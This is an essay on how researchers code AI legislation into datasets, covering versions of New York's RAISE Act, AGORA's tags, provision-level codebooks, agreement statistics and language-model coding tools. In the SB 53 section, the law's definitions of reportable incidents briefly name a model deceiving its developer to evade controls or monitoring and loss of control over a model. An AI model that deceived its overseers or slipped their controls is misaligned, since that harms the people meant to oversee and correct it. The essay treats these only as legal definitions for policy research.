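The same rule can appear in several documents. For example, the New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary* marks the Assembly's version of the RAISE Act "same as" Senate bill S6953. On 12 June 2025 the Assembly substituted the Senate's bill for its own and passed it, according to the action history in Plural Policy's *S 6953*, so the act became law under the Senate number. The sponsor's announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), gives both numbers, and AGORA has a record under the Assembly's. The simplest solution is to give the pair one row, filed under the number that passed, with the other number in a separate field. Someone studying which legislators sponsor AI bills would still want the sponsors' names from both bills.

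A translation should share a row with the original, since both are texts of the same instrument. Schwab and colleagues stored each foreign provision in the original language and in English. For Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, which nobody on the team read well enough, they used machine translation, translated the result back to check it, and sent important discrepancies to experts. Keeping the original matters most for checking how strong a duty is. If the English says "must" where the original is closer to "should", a recommendation becomes a legal requirement in the data, and only someone with the original can correct the error.

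When a later instrument partly replaces an earlier one, the mapping keeps both and links them. It drops instruments that have been completely replaced. This works well for a snapshot of current law, here as of 30 July 2026, but a study of what governments have tried and abandoned also needs the dropped texts.

### The RAISE Act, version by version

A dataset needs all of these rules to handle New York's RAISE Act. The legislature marks successive texts of a bill with letters. Print A of the Senate bill, as the New York State Senate published it, required an annual outside audit and protected employees who reported dangers. Print B, which followed on 9 June 2025, contained neither provision. Both chambers passed print B three days later.

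Governor Hochul signed print B on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that she objected in her memorandum to its "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The replacement, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), dates from 8 January 2026. The table shows how the codes for one law change across the three texts.

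| Code | Print A (never passed) | Print B (signed December 2025) | S. 8828 (signed March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| What makes a developer "large" | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
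| Deaths or serious injuries that define the worst harms | 100 or more | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Public report with each new model | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No | No | Yes |
| Takes effect | 90 days after becoming law | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

Only the row for the 72-hour deadline stays the same, and it is misleading because the two texts apply the deadline to different incidents. Print B applied it to the theft or escape of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if there was demonstrable evidence that this raised the risk of critical harm. In S. 8828, unauthorised access to the weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A company whose weights were stolen, but where the theft had not yet led to death or injury, might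 have had to report it under print B but probably would not under S. 8828. The dataset therefore needs a separate field for what triggers the deadline.

A broad tag can also hide a change. Print A bans the deployment of dangerous models. S. 8828 has no such ban, but it forbids large developers to deploy a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The tag "restricts deployment" would be true of both texts. The maximum fine for a first violation also fell, from $10 million in print A to $1 million in S. 8828.

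Even the date the Act came into force is hard to establish. The ninetieth day after the December signing was 19 March 2026, and the governor signed the postponement eight days later. Going by the two texts, the original Act was in force for those eight days. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force* marks it "in force" from 19 March. A separate record for the rewritten law, Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force*, shows it "in grace period" on 19 March and "adopted" on 20 March. According to BillSponsor, the bill went to the governor on 20 March, a week before she signed it. Digital Policy Alert has a third record for the later start of the duties. Someone counting laws by their "in force" dates could easily count this one twice.

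Between December and March, many readers were working from a text that was not yet law. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) states that it analyses the agreed amendments and that the statute "as literally enacted" still used compute costs to define the companies covered. Comparison charts from the Future of Privacy Forum show how much the choice of text matters. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck compared print B with California's law and found a ban on deployment in New York that California lacked, along with a different definition of the worst harms. Gluck's revised chart, based on the agreed amendments, showed no such ban and identical definitions of catastrophic risk. But it still describes New York as requiring "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, a phrase from the earlier text that does not appear in S. 8828. Errors like this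 are a good reason to code from the law itself.

Official pages and archives can be out of date too. A stored copy of the New York State Senate's page for the original bill shows print A. AGORA's record, Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, contains the definitions from print B. A commenter on *RTFB*, a blog post about the Act, asked where its author had found a definition that differed from the one on the Senate's website. One careful researcher could therefore conclude that New York requires audits, another that it bans the deployment of dangerous models, and a third that it does neither.

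The choice of version also determines what a comparison of states would find. Most of the 2026 changes bring New York's law into line with California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The two large states would therefore appear to take different approaches to frontier AI in data coded from print B, but to converge in data coded from S. 8828.

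A dataset can hold every version of a law if the law has one identifier and each version has its own row, with the print letter or bill number, the date of the text, and the dates it took effect and stopped being in effect. Analysts can then select the latest enacted row for current law, or keep print A to study the options New York considered, including the proposed audit that legislators removed before the vote.

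## Coding what each law requires

Once a researcher chooses which version of a law to use, coders turn its sentences into entries in a table. The labels in their codebook limit the questions that researchers can answer using the table. AGORA's labels mainly describe what a law is about. The codebook Schwab and colleagues wrote for their twenty jurisdictions also records who has to do what.

### AGORA's 77 tags

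Arnold and colleagues sort AGORA's 77 tags into five groups. The table gives one tag from each.

| Group | What the group describes | Example tag | What the example covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | Features of an AI system that make harm more likely | Bias | Undesirable biases in what AI systems produce, including by race or gender |
| Harms | Consequences the law is meant to prevent | Harm to physical health or safety | Death, injury or a shorter lifespan |
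| Governance strategies | Methods for dealing with AI | Evaluation | Requiring or encouraging systematic evaluation of AI systems, or of larger systems that contain AI |
| Incentives | Reasons to comply | Access to business opportunities | Advantages in winning business for those who comply, or their loss for those who do not |
| Application domains | Sectors where people use AI | Transportation | Self-driving vehicles, aerospace, drones and warehouse robots |

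Risk factors and harms are easy to confuse. Poor security in an AI system is a risk factor, and the money someone loses because of it is a harm. The team adapted the risk tags from a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the harm tags from earlier work on a database of AI incidents. The team developed the strategy tags, the largest group, during the first months of coding.

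For the harder tags, the codebook also gives a sample passage and a list of keywords. The keywords for "evaluation" include "audit", "red team", "metric" and "monitor". Keywords help readers find relevant passages, but whether a tag applies depends on its definition.

Coding starts after a screener has saved a document's text and divided it into segments. An annotator reads the whole document and assigns tags, relying only on what the operative text about AI states or clearly implies. A second person, the validator, then reads the whole document and discusses any disagreements with the annotator. Staff swap these roles between documents so that no one person's habits always prevail. They take unresolved problems to the project's leaders and keep a searchable record of past answers.

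In May 2024, fully coded documents had a median of eight tags. Some had none, and one had 43. Coders then tagged each document as a whole, so a reader could not tell which passage each tag referred to. Most documents now have tags for each segment.

### What thematic tags miss

The "evaluation" tag covers both requiring and encouraging evaluation, so it does not separate legal duties from suggestions. The tag is also very broad. AGORA's sample passage for it orders the US Secretary of Defense to set performance measures for adopting AI, and the Illinois audit rule fits the same definition. A researcher who uses the tag to find audit laws will therefore also get many laws that have nothing to do with audits, and will have to read them all to tell which are relevant.

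The "disclosure" tag can cover very different requirements. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring California's 2024 AI Bills in AGORA* defines disclosure as an exchange of information between someone familiar with an AI system and a third party. In Utah, businesses have to disclose many ordinary uses of AI only when a consumer clearly asks, according to the Observatory's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA*. A developer's report to the government about a dangerous failure would get the same tag as a Utah business's answer to a customer.

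A law can also lack tags for reasons that have little to do with its importance. Utah's SB 271 restricts unauthorised impersonations made with AI, but it had no governance strategy tags when the Observatory compared the state's laws, so a chart of strategies would have left it out.

Coding each segment separately loses further information. According to the Observatory's documentation, coders tag each segment "standing alone", without using definitions or cross-references from elsewhere in the document. This keeps the task manageable, but statutes usually define their key terms in one section, impose duties in another and set penalties in a third.

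### Recording each duty

Schwab and colleagues code provisions, normally with one record for each section of a law. If a section puts duties on two parties, each party gets its own record. Coders also split a rule on evaluation if it requires different kinds of test at different times. They fill in these fields:

- who bears the duty, such as the provider of a model, a deployer or a public authority
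- what triggers the duty, copied word for word
- when the party has to act, for example before release, periodically or within a deadline
- who receives the resulting assessment or report
- how much legal force the rule has
- what happens to a party that does not comply

Coders record legal force in two fields. The first is the type of instrument (hard law, soft law, strategy or non-binding), and the second is whether the duty is worded as "must", "should" or "may". Several of the remaining fields apply only to certain kinds of rule. For example, coders record a recipient for risk assessments and incident reports but not for bans.

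These fields support findings that tags cannot. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one provision on assessing systemic risk, so a table of tags would suggest wide agreement. Schwab and colleagues used the recipient field to find that fewer than a quarter of these provisions require anyone to share the assessment with a named authority.

Coders may not guess at what a text leaves out. They record that a rule addresses cyber risk or financial risk only if a passage in the text supports it. A rule does not count as covering financial risk just because it applies to banks.

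The published fields still lack two things that a study of frontier AI laws would need. One is when each duty starts, so the record of the Illinois audit rule would have no field for its 2028 start date. The other is company size, which matters because several American duties depend on revenue.

### How a law decides which models it covers

A separate part of the codebook records how a legal definition brings an AI model into scope. Schwab and colleagues distinguish five mechanisms:

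- a written description, which covers any system that matches it
- a numerical threshold, such as an amount of training compute or a number of parameters
- a decision by a public authority to designate a particular system
- the setting in which someone uses the system
- the kind of content the system produces, such as synthetic images

The codebook calls the threshold mechanism "capability-based". The name is a little misleading when the threshold is set in compute, because compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do.

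A definition can combine mechanisms. California's SB 53, for example, describes a foundation model in words, then limits its frontier rules to foundation models above a compute threshold. Among the seventeen jurisdictions in the mapping that define general-purpose AI or a type of it, fifteen rely only on a description, the kind of content, or both. The other two, the European Union and South Korea, also use thresholds and designation. A compute threshold makes it easier for a developer to tell whether a law applies, because whether a model matches a description may be open to dispute.

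### Three kinds of prohibition

Schwab and colleagues classify bans by what they target. A capability prohibition targets what a system can do, regardless of how anyone uses it. An example would be a law against releasing any model that can design a new pathogen. A use prohibition targets an application or setting, such as using AI to identify people's emotions at work. An outcome prohibition targets a harmful result, such as deaths caused through an AI-run power grid, regardless of the system's design or the user's intent.

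A ban can target a capability, a use or an outcome, and the target determines how the state can detect a breach. To enforce a ban on a capability, somebody has to test the model before release. A regulator can enforce a ban on a use by watching what companies and people do. Enforcing a ban on an outcome depends on reports of harm and on liability afterwards. In the twenty jurisdictions, bans on what people do with AI outnumber bans on what a system can do by nearly four to one, so enforcement usually has to wait until someone has misused a system.

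The researchers chose three categories because a simpler division between behaviours and uses would have put almost every ban under one heading. Legislatures regulate the conduct of people and companies, so even a ban on a dangerous capability normally prohibits something a developer does.

Some bans remain hard to classify. The Emerging Technology Observatory describes California's vetoed AB 1064 as prohibiting chatbots intended for children if they pose risks of emotional or psychological harm. This could be coded as a use prohibition because it covers chatbots intended for children, or as an outcome prohibition because it depends on the risk of harm. The field accepts only one value, so a team would need to write a rule for such cases and apply it to every similar bill.

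### California's incident-reporting duty, coded twice

SB 53 shows how much the choice of codebook matters. The law, as printed in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Section 22757.11(d) defines four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
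- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Under section 22757.13(c), a developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The penalty is in section 22757.15.

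The Emerging Technology Observatory's AGORA record, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts the duty, the definition of an incident, the definition of a frontier developer and the penalty in four different segments of the law. The table applies AGORA's published definitions to the segment containing the duty and compares the result with provision records. The twenty-jurisdiction study did not cover California, so this is a new use of its codebook.

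| Question | AGORA tags on the segment | Provision record: ordinary report | Provision record: urgent report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the rule about? | Safety; harm to physical health or safety; disclosure | Serious incident reporting | Serious incident reporting |
| Who must act? | Not recorded | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer |
| What triggers the duty? | Not recorded | Discovering a critical safety incident | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
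| What is the deadline? | Not recorded | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report? | Not recorded | Office of Emergency Services | An appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency |
| Does the law require it? | Not recorded | Yes ("shall") | Yes ("shall") |
| What is the penalty? | Not in this segment | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

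The tags help people find the law. Someone who knew nothing about SB 53 could find this segment by filtering the archive for safety and disclosure. But New York's 72-hour reporting rule would probably receive the same tags as California's 15-day rule. Only the provision records show that New York allows much less time.

Even applying the tags takes judgment. AGORA's "transparency" tag concerns whether people with an interest in an AI system can get information about it. One coder might apply the tag to this segment because it lets officials pass reports to the legislature, while another might not because the reports go to a government office. The exemption of these reports from California's public records law would help them decide, but it is in the next segment.

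The codebook's default is one provision record per section, split only when there are different bearers or differently timed evaluations. That would have put both deadlines in the same record, but separate records make them easier to compare with other states' deadlines. The field for the type of obligation offers both "Must" and "Report", and "shall report" fits either. "Must" is the better choice because it shows that reporting is compulsory, and the record already shows that the rule concerns reporting.

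The list of consequences includes administrative fines and criminal penalties but no civil penalties. California's penalty is civil, and only the state's attorney general can seek it, by going to court. Coding it as an administrative fine would suggest that an agency can impose it, so the accurate entry is "Other", with the statute's words beside it.

Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the civil penalty applies only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but not face this penalty. A catalogue that recorded only whether the law has a penalty would hide this difference.

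The codebook counts a law as requiring serious incident reporting only if it covers incidents that caused actual harm. SB 53 qualifies because three of its four kinds of incident involve actual harm. If a state required reports only for the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer and raises the risk of catastrophe, its entry would be a confirmed absence, even though many safety researchers would consider that an important reporting duty.

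Finally, SB 53 lets a developer comply by following a federal reporting rule that the Office of Emergency Services has designated as at least roughly equivalent. None of the published fields covers this kind of alternative. A note would be enough for one law, but a researcher who found the same clause in several states should add a field.

### Measuring whether coders agree

Inter-coder agreement measures how often people working separately give the same text the same label. AGORA's usual validation step does not measure this, because the validator reviews tags that someone else has already chosen.

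The simplest measure is the percentage of texts on which two coders agree. It is misleading for rare tags. Two people who hardly ever apply a tag will agree on nearly every text, even if they cannot recognise the few that deserve it. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 therefore both adjust for agreement by chance, using the same formula:

(P − C) / (1 − C)

P is the share of texts on which the coders agree, and C is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The two statistics calculate C differently. If *a* and *b* are the shares of texts that each coder tags, and *m* is the average of the two, then:

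- for kappa, C = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)
- for AC1, C = 2*m*(1 − *m*)

Kappa calculates chance agreement as if both coders tagged texts at random, each at their usual rate. AC1 is based on the assumption that coders guess only on difficult texts, and that half of those guesses match. It estimates the share of guesses as 4*m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the share of texts given the tag. This estimate is largest when the tag applies to half the texts.

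Suppose two coders read 100 texts and decide whether each contains a rare rule.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 2 | 3 |
| **Coder A: no** | 2 | 93 |

They agree on 95 texts, so P is 0.95. Coder A tagged 5 percent of the texts and coder B tagged 4 percent.

For kappa, C is 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.96, or 0.914. Kappa is then 0.036 / 0.086, or about 0.42.

For AC1, *m* is 0.045 and C is 2 × 0.045 × 0.955, or about 0.086. AC1 is then 0.864 / 0.914, or about 0.95.

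The low kappa reflects a real problem. Between them, the coders tagged seven texts, but both tagged only two of these. Someone using these data to list the laws with this rule would get a noticeably different list from each coder. But kappa also depends on how common a tag is. If the coders had again disagreed on five texts, but the tag applied to about half of the 100, kappa would be about 0.90. When few texts have the tag, a single coding decision can also change kappa sharply. If coder B had tagged just one of the three texts that only coder A tagged, kappa would rise from 0.42 to 0.58.

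A high AC1 shows that the coders seldom disagree across the whole set, but not that they can find a rare rule. If coder A tagged five of 100 texts and coder B tagged none, they would still agree on 95 texts. AC1 would be about 0.95, while kappa would be zero. A dataset's publisher should therefore give the counts as well as a statistic, especially for rare rules such as mandatory outside audits.

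### AGORA's reliability test

To test AGORA's coding, Arnold and colleagues chose 21 documents of different types and from different jurisdictions. For each document, two pairs with no member in common, each consisting of an annotator and a validator, coded all 77 tags. The test therefore compared validated coding, not individual annotators' first attempts. The reported agreement (AC1) was .83, and scores for individual tags ranged from .43 to 1.

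An average of .83 suggests that a second team would usually make the same decisions, but most of those decisions are to leave a tag off. The average document in AGORA had about 10 of the 77 tags, so if the test documents were typical, an average tag would have appeared in only about three of them, which is very little evidence of whether coders can recognise it. The wide range also makes the average an unreliable guide to any particular tag, and the published results do not list the weakest ones.

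The published figures also seem to be mislabelled. Arnold and colleagues report a second statistic, Guilford's G, as 91.4 on average and 71.4 for the lowest-scoring tag. For a yes-or-no tag, G is twice the raw agreement minus one, and AC1 can never be lower than G. But the reported AC1 values, .83 and .43, are both lower. Most likely, 91.4 and 71.4 are raw percentages of agreement and .83 and .43 are values of G, since the formula converts the first pair into the second. If so, the two teams disagreed about the lowest-scoring tag on 6 of the 21 documents, and the true average AC1 is somewhat higher than .83.

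The test dates from when AGORA tagged whole documents. Choosing the right segment is harder, because two coders can agree that a law contains an evaluation rule but tag different passages. The score is also a poor guide to records that have not been through the second reading, such as SB 53's, for which the Observatory lists 16 governance strategies and two incentives, all awaiting validation.

Schwab and colleagues consulted outside experts, who could point out a missing law or a misunderstood legal system, but these reviews did not measure how often a second coder would choose the same value for each field.

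### Common coding errors

Coders can agree perfectly and still be wrong, especially if they all use the same summary. SB 53's official digest, which the California Legislature prints above the text of the law, states that the Office of Emergency Services must create a way to report incidents but omits the developer's duty to report them. AGORA's unvalidated summary also omits that duty, and the Observatory's article on California describes only a new reporting "mechanism". Two people coding from any of these would probably agree that, on incident reporting, the state has a duty and developers do not.

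Law firms' summaries can introduce other mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the 15-day duty as applying only to large developers, and its list of critical safety incidents leaves out deception by a model. Mayer Brown (2025) correctly applies the duty to any frontier developer. Someone with only these two summaries would know that at least one was wrong but would need the statute to find out which.

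An accurate summary of an earlier version is just as risky. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a version of SB 53 in which developers report to the attorney general and a catastrophe means more than 100 deaths. Under the enacted law, they report to the Office of Emergency Services, and the threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Both versions have a 15-day deadline, so checking only the deadline would not reveal the error.

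Another common mistake is to read "may" as "shall". In one sentence of section 22757.13(d) of SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services "shall" review developers' reports and "may" review those from the public. A coder who missed the difference would record that the state must review every report from the public. Under the same section, developers "may" amend a report and, as in the Illinois Act, are only encouraged to report incidents with smaller models. Coding either provision as a duty would overstate what the law requires.

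A coder can make the opposite mistake with "should". In some guidance the word only signals advice, but in other documents a regulator expects companies to follow the recommendation or explain why they have not. Schwab and colleagues give the two uses different codes, so an analyst can separate them without treating either as "must".

Researchers also go wrong by treating a large number of provisions as a sign of strict regulation. The United Kingdom has ten provisions under which public authorities assess systemic risks from AI, but none is in binding law. South Korea has five binding provisions on assessing these risks. Japan and Kenya have economy-wide rules in all four areas that Schwab and colleagues studied, but none of these rules is in binding law.

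Drafting style also affects the count. Section 22757.13 of SB 53 sets two reporting deadlines for developers and requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up reporting channels, review what developers send and keep company secrets out of its annual report. Under the one-record-per-section rule, with separate records for each bearer, the section produces two records, one for developers and one for the Office. Another state could put each duty in its own section and produce five or more records without requiring anything more of developers. To compare how demanding the laws are, an analyst would have to select the binding duties on developers and compare their triggers, deadlines and penalties.

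## Using language models to code laws

Under AGORA's method, two people read every document in full, and recording each duty separately takes even longer. Some researchers now use large language models for this work, which can label a thousand laws in a few hours. However, a model's errors can affect more of the data than a person's, because a model can make the same mistake in every law that uses a certain phrase, while a person who misreads a definition mislabels only their own batch of documents.

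### From a statute to a checked label

Suppose a researcher wants a model to find every state law that requires AI developers to hire an outside auditor. The researcher should first split each law into passages, preferably by section, so that every label points to a numbered provision. Splitting can separate a duty from the definitions it depends on, as it does in California's SB 53, so the researcher should send the definitions with each passage. If a law is short, the model can take the whole text and answer section by section.

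Next, the researcher gives the model the codebook, where each entry usually needs more than a name and a one-line definition. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers read published studies and then had GPT-5.5 draft entries that defined which cases count as yes, no or borderline. An entry for outside audits might classify a law as yes if it requires developers to hire an independent auditor, no if it only requires them to describe how they use outside assessors, and borderline if it lets a regulator order an audit.

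When a model is given only part of a long codebook, the definition of the correct category may be missing. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) used a codebook with twelve easily confused categories, so a search program selected at most nine relevant entries for each document. The selection included the correct category for 96.9 percent of documents. For the rest, the model had to code the document without that category's definition.

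The third step is to require an exact quotation with every label. A short program can search the official text for the quoted words and reject the label if they aren't there. This catches invented provisions but not misreadings. New York's law makes developers describe how third parties assess catastrophic risk, and a model could quote that passage accurately but wrongly label it an audit duty. A person who sees the quotation can quickly spot the mistake. *When F1 Is Not Enough* also requires the model to name the strongest rival category and the part of the codebook that rules it out, so the person can check that reasoning too.

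Then someone codes a sample by hand, without seeing the model's answers, and compares the two sets of codes. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) proposes using disagreement between models to decide where experts should focus when revising a codebook. That saves time, but experts who look only where the models disagree will miss any error that all the models share.

Finally, the researcher corrects the codebook and reruns the model on every law, including those it had coded correctly, because wording that fixes one error can cause another.

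### Do models follow the codebook?

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that a language model estimates what text is likely to come next. A category's name therefore carries associations from the model's training. If the codebook has a category called "audit", the model may apply the codebook's definition, or it may label passages about anything usually associated with the word.

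*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) tests whether models follow a codebook's definitions or rely on its label names by reassigning the definitions in three codebooks for political texts. To do the same with AI laws, a researcher could put the definition of "disclosure" under the name "evaluation". A model that followed the codebook would then label disclosure rules as "evaluation". In the paper's tests, models rarely followed the reassigned definitions. Fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples) strengthened the original pairing of names and meanings without reliably making the models follow definitions. Higher accuracy therefore does not prove that a model is applying the codebook more faithfully.

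The test is artificial, since the names and definitions in an ordinary codebook mostly agree and a model that relied on names would usually be right. It would make mistakes when a definition is narrower than its name. For example, Schwab and colleagues count "serious incident reporting" only if actual harm occurred. A model relying on the name would probably also count a duty to report near-misses, and would then record the provision as present in laws where it should be recorded as absent.

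A simple way to check whether category names affect a model's labels is to run the model twice with the same definitions, once with the real names and once with neutral ones such as "Category 14". If a passage's label changes between runs, the label depends partly on the name, and a person should read the passage.

### The MIT and CSET governance map

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that classifies AI risks, and CSET, which hosts AGORA, are mapping AI governance documents by using language models to code them. In a pilot reported in October 2025, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then classified more than 950 AGORA texts (Mylius, Slattery et al., *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2025). The April 2026 update uses a copy of AGORA from 23 March and covers more than 1,000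 texts (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026).

The model rates how well each document covers each risk on a list. It also classifies each document by its legal status and by the sectors, actors, kinds of AI system and stages of a system's life it applies to. Users can, for example, select enacted documents that mention a compute threshold. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, in the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven, summarises the April report and describes two changes since the pilot. The team replaced a five-point scale with a more reliable three-point one (no, minimal or good coverage) and rewrote the instructions to make the model less overconfident.

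The table shows which risks and sectors the most and fewest documents cover. The data come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* and *Sectors covered*.

| | Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Security vulnerabilities and attacks; governance failure; lack of capability or robustness; loss of privacy; lack of transparency | AI welfare and rights; risks from many AI systems interacting; economic and cultural devaluation of human effort; concentration of power; environmental harm |
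| Sectors | Public administration; scientific research and development; information; national security | Accommodation, food and other services; management and support services; real estate |

The project acknowledges that one of these results, the place of "Governance failure" among the most covered risks, is unusable. The category is meant for the risk that laws and oversight fail to keep up with AI. An asterisk beside it leads to a note that the model's understanding of the term is "not correct enough" to support this ranking. The category was also among the top three in the pilot. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has another version of the page that lists the category without the asterisk, above a more general warning that the model finds too much coverage in texts with governance-related language. Nearly every AI law has such language, so this bias could inflate the category's coverage across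 most of the archive. This may be another case of a model relying on a category's name.

The low counts are probably safer to rely on than the high ones. If the model tends to report coverage that isn't there, the true number of documents on AI welfare or interacting systems is likely to be even lower than its count.

It is harder to say why so few texts cover these risks. The *AI Governance Map* suggests that legislators care more about model safety than about human-centred risks, though it adds that the subject may be too new. But most of the texts are US federal documents in English, and many are only proposals. Congress sets rules for federal agencies and for defence, which alone could put public administration and national security among the most covered sectors. The map therefore can't show that governments worldwide neglect sectors such as restaurants or real estate.

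According to learnbydoingwithsteven, the model classed the vast majority of documents as binding "hard law", but only 44 percent of those are in force. Another 43 percent are defunct and 12 percent are proposals. Users who want only laws in force therefore need to select "enacted" as well as "hard law".

### How well has anyone tested the coding?

CSET's announcement of the pilot names the winning model but doesn't report how closely its labels matched the reviewers'. Six documents would also reveal little about accuracy on rare categories. If one document in fifty covers a particular risk, a random sample of six has an 89 percent chance of including none that do. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation study is still under way. In the meantime, it uses spot checks to find mistakes and asks users to treat the patterns as indicative.

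The group has published agreement figures for a related project, which classifies news reports of AI incidents. In MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts separately classified ten incidents under five schemes and then resolved their disagreements. The team compared eight models' classifications with the agreed answers. For ordered ratings, it measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

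The scheme most relevant to coding laws classified incidents by the EU AI Act's risk levels. The two experts had an agreement score of 0.56, while four of the eight models scored below zero, which is worse than chance. The team had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human score on every scheme.

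This suggests that unclear instructions caused much of the trouble, but the test is weak evidence that the problem is fixed, because the team wrote the clarifications after seeing the errors on these ten incidents and then measured success on the same ten. It plans to hold back new incidents for the next study. The human standard was also low in places, since the experts scored only 0.31 against each other on the severity of harms. The comparison slightly favours the models, because each expert was compared with one fallible colleague, while the models were compared with an answer that two people had discussed.

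The pilot also measured how often a model gave the same answer to the same incident over three runs. Opus 4.6 averaged 94 percent and the smaller Haiku 4.5 averaged 69 percent. A researcher who ran a model like Haiku once would publish many labels that a second run would change. Newer models may well do better on all these measures, but each one needs to be tested before it is used.

### Scoring proposals by similarity

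*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, July 2026) presents a different kind of tool, which scores a document from 0 to 100 on five policy aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each aim has a weighted list of components, 31 in all. In the safety list, testing counts for 25 percent, incident reporting for 15 and third-party audits for 10. The team interviewed 24 experts about the lists, but the experts found the numerical weights too abstract to criticise.

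The tool cuts a document into 200-word passages, each overlapping the next by 50 words. An embedding model converts each passage and each component's definition into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The tool then compares every passage with every definition using cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists point in the same direction. For each component, it keeps the score of the best-matching passage.

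Carvão and colleagues developed the instrument on 91 policies, mostly American, and tried it on 883 US government documents from AGORA. Of the 91 policies, 73 scored highest on the aim they were chosen to illustrate. The instrument did poorly on safety and security, where the twenty example policies averaged 53.3 on that aim and 54.7 on national security. They consider the overlap a finding, since cybersecurity serves both aims, but it also means the score can't be used to distinguish the two.

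Comparisons between documents are even less reliable. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, scores 50.31 on antitrust, while the AI part of a US defence authorisation act scores 49.29. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that the AI part of the defence act is almost as much about competition as the competition law. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that embedding models tend to produce scores within a narrow range, and most of theirs fall between 40 and 65.

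They also gave the same components to six commercial language models. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Thinking both scored the Digital Markets Act at 100 on antitrust, and at 2.5 and 0 respectively on industrial policy. The researchers conclude that such models capture only a law's headline subject and miss the detail in the rest. This may be true of some laws, but the study has no human scores to show which method is closer to the text, and the commercial models' scores look reasonable for a competition law. On the AGORA documents, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and the instrument assigned similar numbers of documents to three of the aims and differed mainly over safety and national security. The similar totals are only mild evidence that the methods agree, because two methods can reach the same total with different documents.

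The similarity score measures subject matter, which is its main limit for coding duties. Carvão and colleagues warn that it does not distinguish a provision that promotes something from one that restricts or exempts it. A bill to free AI developers from third-party audits could therefore score highly on audits. The tool shows the passages behind each score, so it can still help someone find the sections to read.

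### Asking questions across 68 jurisdictions

*Navigating Global AI Regulation* (Ford, Rane and Leavy, 2026) presents a question-answering system that draws on 242 documents from 68 jurisdictions. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. The team split legislation by article or section, and other documents into blocks of about 1,000 characters, which gave 38,750 passages.

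If a question is about a numbered article, the system retrieves that article directly. For a question about one country, it searches that country's documents and ranks enacted laws above bills and strategies. For a comparison, it searches all documents and takes the best passage from each jurisdiction in turn, so that one country doesn't fill the results.

The researchers tested it on 50 questions, half about one jurisdiction and half comparing jurisdictions. A second language model graded each answer from 0 to 1 on "faithfulness", the share of its claims that the retrieved passages support, and "relevancy", how fully it addresses the question.

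| | Faithfulness | Relevancy |
|---|---|---|
| One jurisdiction (25 questions) | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Comparisons (24 of 25 questions) | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The missing comparison was between African Union and Asian approaches, for which the system failed to identify the jurisdictions and retrieved nothing. Five other questions scored zero for relevancy because the retrieved documents did not cover the subject well enough. When the team asked how Egypt's and India's AI strategies compare, the system described Egypt's in detail and reported that its sources had no specific information about India's. That answer scored 0.86 for faithfulness and zero for relevancy. The collection contained two Indian documents, but the search had found Egyptian passages that matched the question better. Taking passages from each country in turn can't help if no passages from one of the countries reach the shortlist.

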